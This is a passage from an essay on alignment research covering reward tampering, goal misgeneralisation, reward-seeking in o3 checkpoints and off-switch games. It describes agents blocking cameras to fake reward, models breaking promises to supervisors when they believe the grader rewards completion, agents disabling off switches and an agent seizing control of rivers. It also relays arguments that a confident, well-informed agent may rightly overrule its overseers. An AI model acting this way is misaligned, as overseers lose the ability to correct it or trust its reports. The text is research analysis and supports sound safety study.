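In 2022, Langosco and co-authors described an agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this agent as an example of correct behaviour for the wrong reason.

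This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent received the reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct throughout, and the agent didn't interfere with it. The agent also didn't learn to pursue the reward, because running past the coin earns nothing. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that made a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. It recognised which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising signs of the disease.

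The same thing could happen with the magic box. If every project that raised the reading in training also made the coast greener, the network might come to want green coasts. Unlike the agent that spread weed along the shore because of a wrong prediction, this network could predict the weed's effects correctly and still plant more of it.

A limited set of correct rewards fits more than one goal, so the network could learn the wrong one even if the signal specifies value correctly and the network cannot alter it.

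### What can the rewards rule out?

Wider training should correct the network's preference for green coasts. If some of the training projects involve weed, the reading will fall when the weed spreads, and the updates will weaken that preference. Demski thinks wider training can't correct a system that is interested in the reward process itself.

Demski agrees with Turner that it isn't true by definition that reinforcement learners try to control their reward. But he worries that no feedback can count against a system that does, because an accurate model of the process that produces the rewards will always predict them at least as well as any other model. Turner answers that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to rewarded behaviour and isn't meant to teach the network to predict reward. He doubts that trained agents choose their aims by comparing hypotheses about reward.

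Demski's point doesn't depend on prediction, however. It can be restated in terms of the rewards that networks with different aims would earn. Suppose three equally capable networks meet the following situations in training:

| Training situation | Wants a better world | Wants a high reading | Wants a green coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projects | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Projects where weed is available | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
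| Projects where the camera is easy to cover | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The projects with weed in them count against the network that wants a green coast, and those with an exposed camera favour the network that wants a high reading. But no row could favour wanting a better world over wanting a high reading, because a network that wants a high reading will do whatever gets the most reward. If the trainers subtract reward whenever they notice a covered camera, that network will leave the camera alone when it expects them to notice.

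Demski is therefore right about what rewards can rule out, at least for networks equally good at pursuing their aims. Turner's reply still matters, because the table doesn't show which network training will produce. If the camera is secure throughout training, a network that wants a better world and one that wants a high reading get exactly the same reward. The outcome then depends on which aim the network forms first and how easily each develops.

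Demski claims more broadly that almost any kind of feedback has this weakness, including the correct answers used in supervised learning. The human simulator in the vault example is a case of it.

### Planning with a learned value function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has studied a kind of agent that falls between Turner's and Cohen's. It learns a value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will lead to, and it chooses plans that this function rates highly. The estimate may differ from the reward the agent would actually receive.

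Byrnes groups this design with observation-utility agents because it has no automatic incentive to wirehead. It will want to wirehead only if its value function comes to rate wireheading highly. He compares it to people, some of whom are hedonists. Demski accepts the description but calls the situation a mess, because it is hard to see what evidence would eventually rule out the wireheading interpretation.

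Experience could change which plan the agent prefers. Suppose its value function rates honest work at 0.7. The agent has never covered the camera, and the function rates that plan at 0.1 because it resembles other kinds of sabotage. Then a sheet of paper marked "1" blows in front of the lens, and the agent receives a reward of 1. If each such accident moves the rating halfway towards the reward received, the rating rises to 0.55 after the first and 0.775 after the second, at which point the agent prefers covering the camera with the paper to honest work.

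In 2025 Byrnes wrote about the kind of agent David Silver and Richard Sutton propose, which never stops learning. Whenever such an agent does something unfamiliar, it trains on the result, so it can't stay mistaken about the reward for long. Byrnes mentions two exceptions: irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids. The monk deliberately avoids the drug, and an agent that wanted healthy deltas and understood its training might keep paper away from the camera for the same reason, to prevent its value function from changing.

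Continual learning with a perfect box would therefore correct the preference for green coasts, but it would also teach the agent about the paper if the agent ever came across it. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. That reward can be wrong even without tampering, because those figures may look good while the user is ill. A perfect box would remove this kind of error, but it would not prevent tampering.

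### Which traits spread during training?

In 2026 several groups began to study training as biologists study evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait goes with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For small updates,

change in the trait's level ≈ step size × covariance of trait and reward.

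Suppose half of a network's project reports are cheerful. Projects with cheerful reports have an average reward of 0.8 and the others 0.6, because the network happens to be cheerful when it has found a good plan. The covariance between cheerfulness and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.05. With a step size of 1, the share of cheerful reports rises from 50 to 55 per cent, although cheerfulness did nothing to improve the world.

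The experiment used small language models. The researchers gave each prompt-answer pair a fixed score of 0 or 1 for an artificial trait and based the reward on a hidden measure of the answer's quality. They varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start. Traits that correlated positively with quality spread, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the Price equation tracked both changes very well. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread.

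Here the models acquired more of a trait that the reward did not measure, even though the reward followed quality and nothing tampered with it. This bears directly on a perfect oracle, but it doesn't establish that correct rewards would spread a harmful aim, because the trait was only a label that the researchers had attached to answers. A harmful aim could spread this way only if it were already present and correlated with good performance during training.

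The outcome of training depends heavily on how common a trait is at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the results of reinforcement learning from two measurements made before it begins: how often the model already shows a behaviour, and how much more reward that behaviour earns than the alternatives. With a single learning constant fitted to one run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same constant also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

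In the simplest equation of this type, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds rises by a constant amount per step for a given advantage. If that amount is 0.005, a behaviour that starts in one answer out of ten appears in half of all answers after about 440 steps, while one that starts in one answer out of a thousand needs about 1,380. A behaviour with no advantage stays as common as it was at the start. If the camera is secure, wanting a high reading has no advantage over wanting a better world, so training would leave the balance between them roughly unchanged.

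#### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

An aim can also spread because it is useful in many different tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. If *P* is the probability of reasoning about reward, then

expected reward = *P* × (reward when reasoning about reward) + (1 − *P*) × (reward otherwise).

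In the model, the second kind of performance is called local skill because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. Training can improve both kinds of performance and also change *P*.

Suppose a system starts out reasoning about reward in one attempt out of a thousand, and this earns 0.3 more than local habits do until the habits catch up after 1,000 rounds of training. Each round in each environment adds 0.01 times the difference in reward to the log-odds of reasoning about reward, and this gain carries over fully to the other environments. The local habits don't carry over, so the system has to learn them separately in each environment, and they take just as long to catch up. With one environment, the log-odds rise by 3 over the 1,000 rounds, and the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward reaches only 2 per cent. With three environments,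 the log-odds rise by 9, and the share reaches 89 per cent.

This calculation is cruder than the published model but has the same mechanism. *Physics of RL* predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that a model that rarely reasons about reward at the start needs more diversity before such reasoning takes over. The essay warns against taking the details too seriously, since it sorts every attempt into two classes and assumes that reward-seeking reasoning doesn't benefit from local skills. One reader pointed out that usefulness across environments can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic is also useful nearly everywhere.

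A wish to make the world better would also be useful in every environment where a perfect signal supplied the reward. Training across diverse environments should therefore favour it over local habits, just as it favours reward-seeking. With a flawed grader, reward-seeking has an extra advantage wherever the grader overrates something. A perfect signal removes that advantage, but it doesn't give the wish for a better world an advantage over reward-seeking.

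Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and others wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and checked the framework on several training set-ups. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The framework applies whether the reward is right or wrong, so it could in principle describe training with a perfect box.

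### When the signal is wrong

Most experiments on language models involve imperfect signals. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as cheating that scores highly without solving the task as intended. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the grader's tests and returns the expected answers. These are failures of the signal, because the reward function gives a high score to bad work.

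Training against a monitor that penalises cheating can reinforce the kinds of cheating it misses, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab. Hu and colleagues sent the parameter updates from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors missed.

A wrong reward can affect behaviour beyond the task. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. This may be because the models learned to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. A perfect oracle would prevent the original mistake, because it would score a cheat by its effect on the world.

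One remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The hack then counts as following instructions, so rewarding it should be less likely to teach the model to disregard what people want. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, doubts that trainers can currently predict whether this works as intended. The training may strengthen instruction-following, or it may strengthen reward-seeking that appears only in certain circumstances.

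Puria's distinction between actions and motivations also applies to a correct reward. A network may build the fish pass because it wants a healthy river or because it wants a high reading. In either case, the box correctly shows 0.8, and the update strengthens both the behaviour and whichever motive produced it. An evaluator could do more, since trainers could ask it about a future in which they had released the finished network. But they would have to describe what the network would do in that future, which is what they were trying to find out.

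### Measuring whether language models seek reward

Højmark and his co-authors at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to tell such motives apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. OpenAI explains that the grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation program in testing or a monitor after release. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

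A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as both authorities want the same thing. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about them. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on them:

- One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of programming and that users or developers preferred another.
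- The other copy learned the reverse.

If the copies write code in different styles, each using the one it thinks the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to the grader's wishes. The documents described what each authority wanted but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't simply imitate behavior it had read about.

The researchers needed to set two authorities against each other because models otherwise apply what they learn about one to the other. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

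To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

They then examined checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly favored the grader over other authorities. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities.

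In another test, this one of honesty, a model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, which makes changes comparable even when the shares are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
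|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion. So those documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that honesty would score better. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both versions of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than the original.

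Models that others had trained to reward-hack shifted even more towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version.

#### What the results mean for the dispute

These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's slogan, because a network can come to act on its beliefs about the grader even though the training algorithm doesn't specify that it should. Højmark and colleagues also cite a study of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in which researchers altered the model's internal representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping the model earn reward.

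The results don't show that the models value reward above everything else, which is the claim Turner denied. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately leaves that question open. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model might attend to its grader in programming tasks, where there are obvious tests to pass, but not in ordinary conversation.

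The experiments also do not show whether a perfect signal would have had the same effect. The researchers tested how the checkpoints responded to beliefs about graders, but did not vary how accurate the graders were during the original training. Reward hacking is common in training on programming tasks, so grader errors may have rewarded o3 for paying attention to its grader. Or anticipating the grader may have worked in many environments, in which case training with an error-free grader might have produced the same behavior.

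*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce a reward-seeker. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied, or its graders may have offered fewer chances to cheat.

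Researchers could test the oracle more directly by training two copies of the same model on the same varied tasks, one with a grader that makes no errors and one with a grader that sometimes rewards bad work. They could then give both copies the contrasting documents. If only the copy with the faulty grader became sensitive to the grader's preferences, errors in the signal would be the likely cause. If both copies did, correcting every reward would not be enough to prevent that sensitivity.

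## What can go wrong if the agent does care about the good itself?

Suppose training succeeds, and the agent wants a better world rather than a high reading from its perfect evaluator. The agent can still do harm, because it may mispredict what its plans will cause, and some mistakes are permanent. It may also have little reason to let people stop it.

### The winning forecast is too high

Suppose the agent compares 100 plans for a river, each of which would lead to a world worth 0.5. It forecasts the result of each plan and submits the forecast to the evaluator. The forecasts are right on average but contain random errors, so the scores spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 0.75. The agent picks the plan with that score, so it expects a world worth about 0.75 but gets one worth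 0.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores happen to be too high, so the chosen plan usually turns out worse than forecast, even if no single forecast is biased. The gap grows with the number of plans. With ten plans the winning score would be about 0.65, and with 10,000 it would be about 0.89, but the result would still be 0.5.

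A perfect evaluator doesn't help here, because it scores the future the agent forecasts, and that forecast is wrong. The agent's own model of the river makes the winning plan look better than it is, much as a flawed grader would in Turner's objection.

If all the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest forecast, though the result will be worse than it expected. The curse does damage when the agent can predict some plans better than others. Suppose the agent can also repair the existing flood barriers, a plan which is worth 0.6 and which it forecasts exactly. It will almost certainly forecast a value above 0.6 for at least one of the 100 uncertain plans, so it will choose one of those instead of the repairs and get only 0.5.

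Differences between the plans' true values reduce the problem, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) gives new figures for a choice among three options. On the scale used here, if the true values are 0.1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.054 and the agent picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time. If they are 0.3 apart, those figures become 0.007 and 98 per cent.

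### Correcting the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior, which here means a belief about how good such plans usually are. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected score is

*m* + (*V* − *m*) × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where *V* is the original score, *m* is the average true value of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose *m* is 0.5, τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.2, and a score of 0.75 shrinks to 0.55. The repairs keep their score of 0.6, so the agent now chooses them.

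A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out that the correction often leaves the choice unchanged. If every forecast is equally uncertain, all the scores shrink by the same proportion and the same plan still scores highest, but the agent has a realistic estimate of how good the result will be.

The agent can partly estimate the prior from the scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical analysis. In the example with 100 equal plans, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is what the errors alone would produce, so the agent can infer that the plans hardly differ and adjust every score to about 0.5.

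But the agent needs to know how large its forecasting errors are. A perfect meter helps, because after carrying out each plan the agent can compare the reading with its forecast. These comparisons cover only the plans it has carried out, though, and the plan it chooses from a very wide search may be unlike any of them.

A wrong prior can undo the correction. If the agent thinks τ is 0.2 when it is really 0.05, a score of 0.75 shrinks only to 0.70, and the agent again rejects the repairs. Some methods tolerate such mistakes fairly well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports one that reduced the bias in simulations and in evaluations at Meta Platforms, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A company can check such a method against many similar experiments, which an agent planning something unprecedented does not have.

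AIXI makes this correction automatically, because it scores a plan by averaging over every world that fits its evidence. An embedded agent can't do the same. Demski and Garrabrant explain that it is smaller than its world, so the true world is not among its hypotheses, and it loses several of the guarantees that Bayesian reasoning normally provides.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent with a poor forecast could try the plan and check how the measure changes. This works if it can undo the plan's effects. In an example from Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, an agent receives a reward of 1 for as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it enters a trap, a state where every later reward is 0 whatever it does. In a second world, action *b* earns the reward and action *a* leads to the trap.

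The agent can't tell the two worlds apart before its first action, so any rule it follows must do badly in at least one of them. If it chooses at random, it has a 50% chance of losing everything. This problem arises even though the rewards are always accurate. An evaluator wouldn't solve it either, because the agent could learn that one state is worth 1 and the other 0 without learning which action leads to which.

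Many learning algorithms avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In any world that a computer program could generate, such an agent's expected reward approaches the most it could still obtain from its present position. This is a fairly weak requirement, which an agent in a trap meets easily because nothing better is available to it.

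The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world brings nearly the maximum reward forever. In that case, any event is certain either to happen or to become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. For example, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. The three researchers call the second outcome incapacitation and compare it to a mental hospital keeping pens away from patients.

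The proof relies on the agent's curiosity. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour ten times and never again. There is a possible world, identical so far to the real one, in which the eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every possible world therefore has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every later attempt, so the agent keeps trying everything for as long as it can. If each attempt at some experiment carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent.

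The theorem covers any event, including the death of the river delta. If an agent with the magic box is certain to find the best policy eventually, it will at some point either kill the delta or lose the ability to do so. The only exception is if the reading stays close to 1 forever. The proof does not depend on how accurate the box is.

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always brings a reward of 0.5. Another action brings 0 until some unknown moment and 1 after it. The agent starts out thinking this moment is as likely to come as not. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever bring a reward falls to about 1 in 103. Another attempt would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action.

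Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something. An agent that stops exploring may likewise miss a much better world. Its caution also depends on its prior, so it has no reason to hold back from a plan it thinks is safe.

### Leaving risky steps to an adviser

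Kosoy addresses this by letting the agent hand a decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The adviser may otherwise perform badly.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the adviser does. At regular intervals, it picks one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates the step to the adviser. With the two swapped worlds, the agent only needs to delegate once, because the adviser takes the safe action and the agent can then repeat it.

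Kosoy proved that the agent's average loss, compared with the best policy, approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. If its effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth and the number of delegated steps grows roughly tenfold, so the agent needs help on a smaller share of its steps. The proof applies only when the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite.

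Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed a similar agent, Mentee, for a much wider range of worlds. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. They tested it on a grid where about a fifth of the squares contained traps, each of which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of its steps and did better than the mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Deferring makes Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee may still walk into a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

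Being able to ask a mentor for help doesn't always make an agent safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that without further conditions, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. If the agent then asks for help in unfamiliar situations, its average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often, even with infinitely many states. This guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor may also perform poorly.

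An oracle can't replace the adviser, because it reports only how good a future is, not which action leads there. People know a lot about which actions lead where. An engineer who had seen another delta wash away, for example, could warn the agent about the silt. But if nobody has dammed a river of that size, the adviser may not know the dangers either.

### Taking power for the right reasons

An agent that understands all this might still conclude that the world would be better if it were in charge. Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might seek power, but in the Hear This Idea interview he called its behaviour good "by definition".

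The number on the box already reflects some objections to a takeover. If people are worse off without control over their own lives, the number will be lower, and the agent will take this into account. Cohen compared the box with a person who reports how satisfied they are. An agent that cared about this person's satisfaction might not take over the world, because the person might be unhappy about it. With the box, the agent holds back only if the takeover would make the world worse overall. If someone thinks it would be wrong to take power even to make the world better, their objection is to something the box doesn't measure.

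Cohen's inference from a good aim to good behaviour also leaves out the possibility that the agent is mistaken. Suppose people manage the rivers, and the world is worth 0.60. The agent could take permanent control of the rivers. If its model of them is right, the world will be worth 0.70. If the model is wrong, the world will be worth 0.10, and nobody will be able to take control back. The takeover increases the world's expected worth only if the model has more than a five in six chance of being right.

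An agent that is 90 per cent sure of its model expects 0.64 and takes over. But if models it trusts this much are right only 75 per cent of the time, the true average is 0.55, and the takeover makes the world worse. A plan like this is prone to the optimiser's curse because the agent has never done anything similar and can't try it out first. People would also have trouble telling this agent from one that only wanted to control the camera, since both would start by making sure nobody could stop them.

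### The off-switch game

People could correct some of these mistakes if the agent let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that wants what a person wants would let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

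Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, compared with 0 for switching off. A rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Without the person, the robot has to choose on the basis of its average estimate of *U*. The key inequality is

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice alone. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

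For example, the value learner's dam is worth 0.8 if power matters more and 0.3 if the delta does. Leaving the river alone is worth 0.61, so *U* is either 0.19 or −0.31. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that power matters more, while the person knows which does.

| Robot's choice | Robot unsure (80 per cent) | Robot certain that *U* = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the dam at once | 0.09 | 0.19 |
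| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational person | 0.152 | 0.19 |
| Wait for a person who wrongly stops one good plan in ten | 0.137 | 0.171 |

The unsure robot gains from waiting because the person will stop the dam if it is a bad idea. Waiting is still worthwhile for this robot with the fallible person in the last row, who stops every bad plan. The certain robot gains nothing by waiting for a rational person and loses 0.019 by waiting for one who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of *U* should wait only if it expects the person to choose rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot has a reason to keep its off switch.

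A perfect evaluator removes the uncertainty this argument depends on. In the original game, the person is the robot's only source of information about value, but a perfect evaluator would be the best possible alternative source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that deference depends on where an agent can get its information, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

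### When the agent should still wait

An agent that knows the value of every outcome may still be uncertain of *U*, because it may not know what the action will lead to. It can then learn something from a person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of case. The human and AI in the game share a goal and know the payoffs, but each can see only part of the situation.

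In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So the AI should sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational person, even though they agree completely about what is good.

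Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without any loss. So if the engineer knows about the silt and an agent with an evaluator doesn't, the agent should wait for the engineer, but it has no need to wait once it knows everything the engineer knows. Giving the person more information doesn't always help, and in some of these games it makes the AI defer less.

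An agent's refusal to defer can be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be unwise to let the toddler switch the car off. If an agent has the true values, knows everything its overseers know and is no more confident than it should be, overruling their mistakes makes the world better.

But an agent with a corrupted copy of the evaluator would reach the same conclusion by the same calculation. Suppose an intact agent proposes the dam, which is worth 0.19 more than leaving the river alone, while a corrupted one proposes a plan that would reduce the value of the world from 0.61 to 0. Suppose also that people wrongly stop one good plan in ten and allow one bad plan in ten. The builders should then prefer an agent that waits for people's decision if they think the chance that its evaluator is corrupted is more than about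 3.3 per cent. An agent that is certain of its evaluator treats that chance as zero, so it won't wait even when its builders have good reason to want it to.

The designers could make the agent take this possibility seriously. The agent would then be uncertain about *U* again and have a reason to listen. But Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even an uncertain agent might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be sure of learning what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies. The agent can't find the right amount of doubt by asking the evaluator whether the connection between them is intact, because the answer would arrive through the same connection.

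## Can the agent be kept from interfering with the signal, and at what cost?

Builders who cannot secure the connection between an agent and its oracle can try to remove the agent's reasons to interfere with it. Decoupled feedback does this by asking the supervisor about an action other than the one the agent takes. Other designs shorten the period the agent plans for, limit how hard it searches, make it distrust anything new, or give it no goals at all. Each gives up some of what a capable agent could achieve with the oracle.

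### An agent that plans only until the door opens

The agent that builds a fortress around its camera does so to secure rewards far in the future. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that has no reason to build one.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent chooses its text to maximise the reward for the current episode only. It could persuade the operator to go out and seize a power station, but this would not increase its reward for the episode, which would have ended when the door opened.

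The agent also has to believe this. Suppose it considers persuading the operator to leave the room and then start a program that changes the memory cell where the computer stored the episode's rewards. The agent would see no value in this plan if it believed its reward was the number the operator typed, but great value if it believed its reward was whatever the cell ends up holding. This is the same distal and proximal problem that the room was built to avoid.

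Cohen and colleagues address this problem by giving a model of the world a lower initial probability the more memory it needs to compute what happens during an episode. If rewards depend only on the room, a model doesn't need to simulate the outside world until the door opens. If they depend on what the operator does later, the model must also simulate events outside before it can output the reward. If each extra unit of memory halves a model's initial probability, a model that needs 30 more units than another starts out about a billionth as probable.

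The designers can make the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models as close to 1 as they like by setting a severe enough penalty. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is thin. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, but this is far from enough to show that every dangerous model needs more memory than the true one.

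The theorem also doesn't cover the period before the agent settles on harmless models. The three researchers argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans involving it.

BoMAI learns from a human mentor much as Mentee does, except that the mentor takes over for whole episodes. BoMAI has the same long-run guarantee, but nobody could run it because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds.

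Even a practical version could only give advice, and it would benefit from convincing the operator even if the advice was wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people who discover a bad answer can come back and ask better questions.

A meter would be nearly useless as BoMAI's reward, because nothing the agent types changes the river before the door opens and the episode ends. An evaluator would be more useful, since it can score a future while the operator is still in the room. But someone has to describe the future that the agent's advice would bring about, and if the agent writes the description, it has a reason to leave out harms that would lower its score, such as silt in the river.

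### Approval in place of later rewards

Google DeepMind researchers have tried short horizons on trained systems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA strengthens it according to

immediate reward + approval,

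where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained this way can still learn long projects, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

Suppose an agent cheats by setting up a stand in front of the camera and then placing a sheet of paper on it. In ordinary training, the reward of 1 for placing the paper also reinforces setting up the stand. With MONA, the reward for setting up the stand depends only on what the overseer thinks of that step. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, or by cheating in a single step, such as holding the paper up by hand.

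One of their experiments, Camera Dropbox, closely resembles the magic box. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. An honest agent therefore scores only once, but one that first blocks the camera's view can score twice.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from DeepMind's released results for small neural networks and adds a trial in which trained classifiers gave the approval.

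| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scores once, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The second row shows the method working under very favourable conditions, because the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. The third row is weak evidence either way, because Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It seldom got even one box into the hole, so it had few chances to put in a second.

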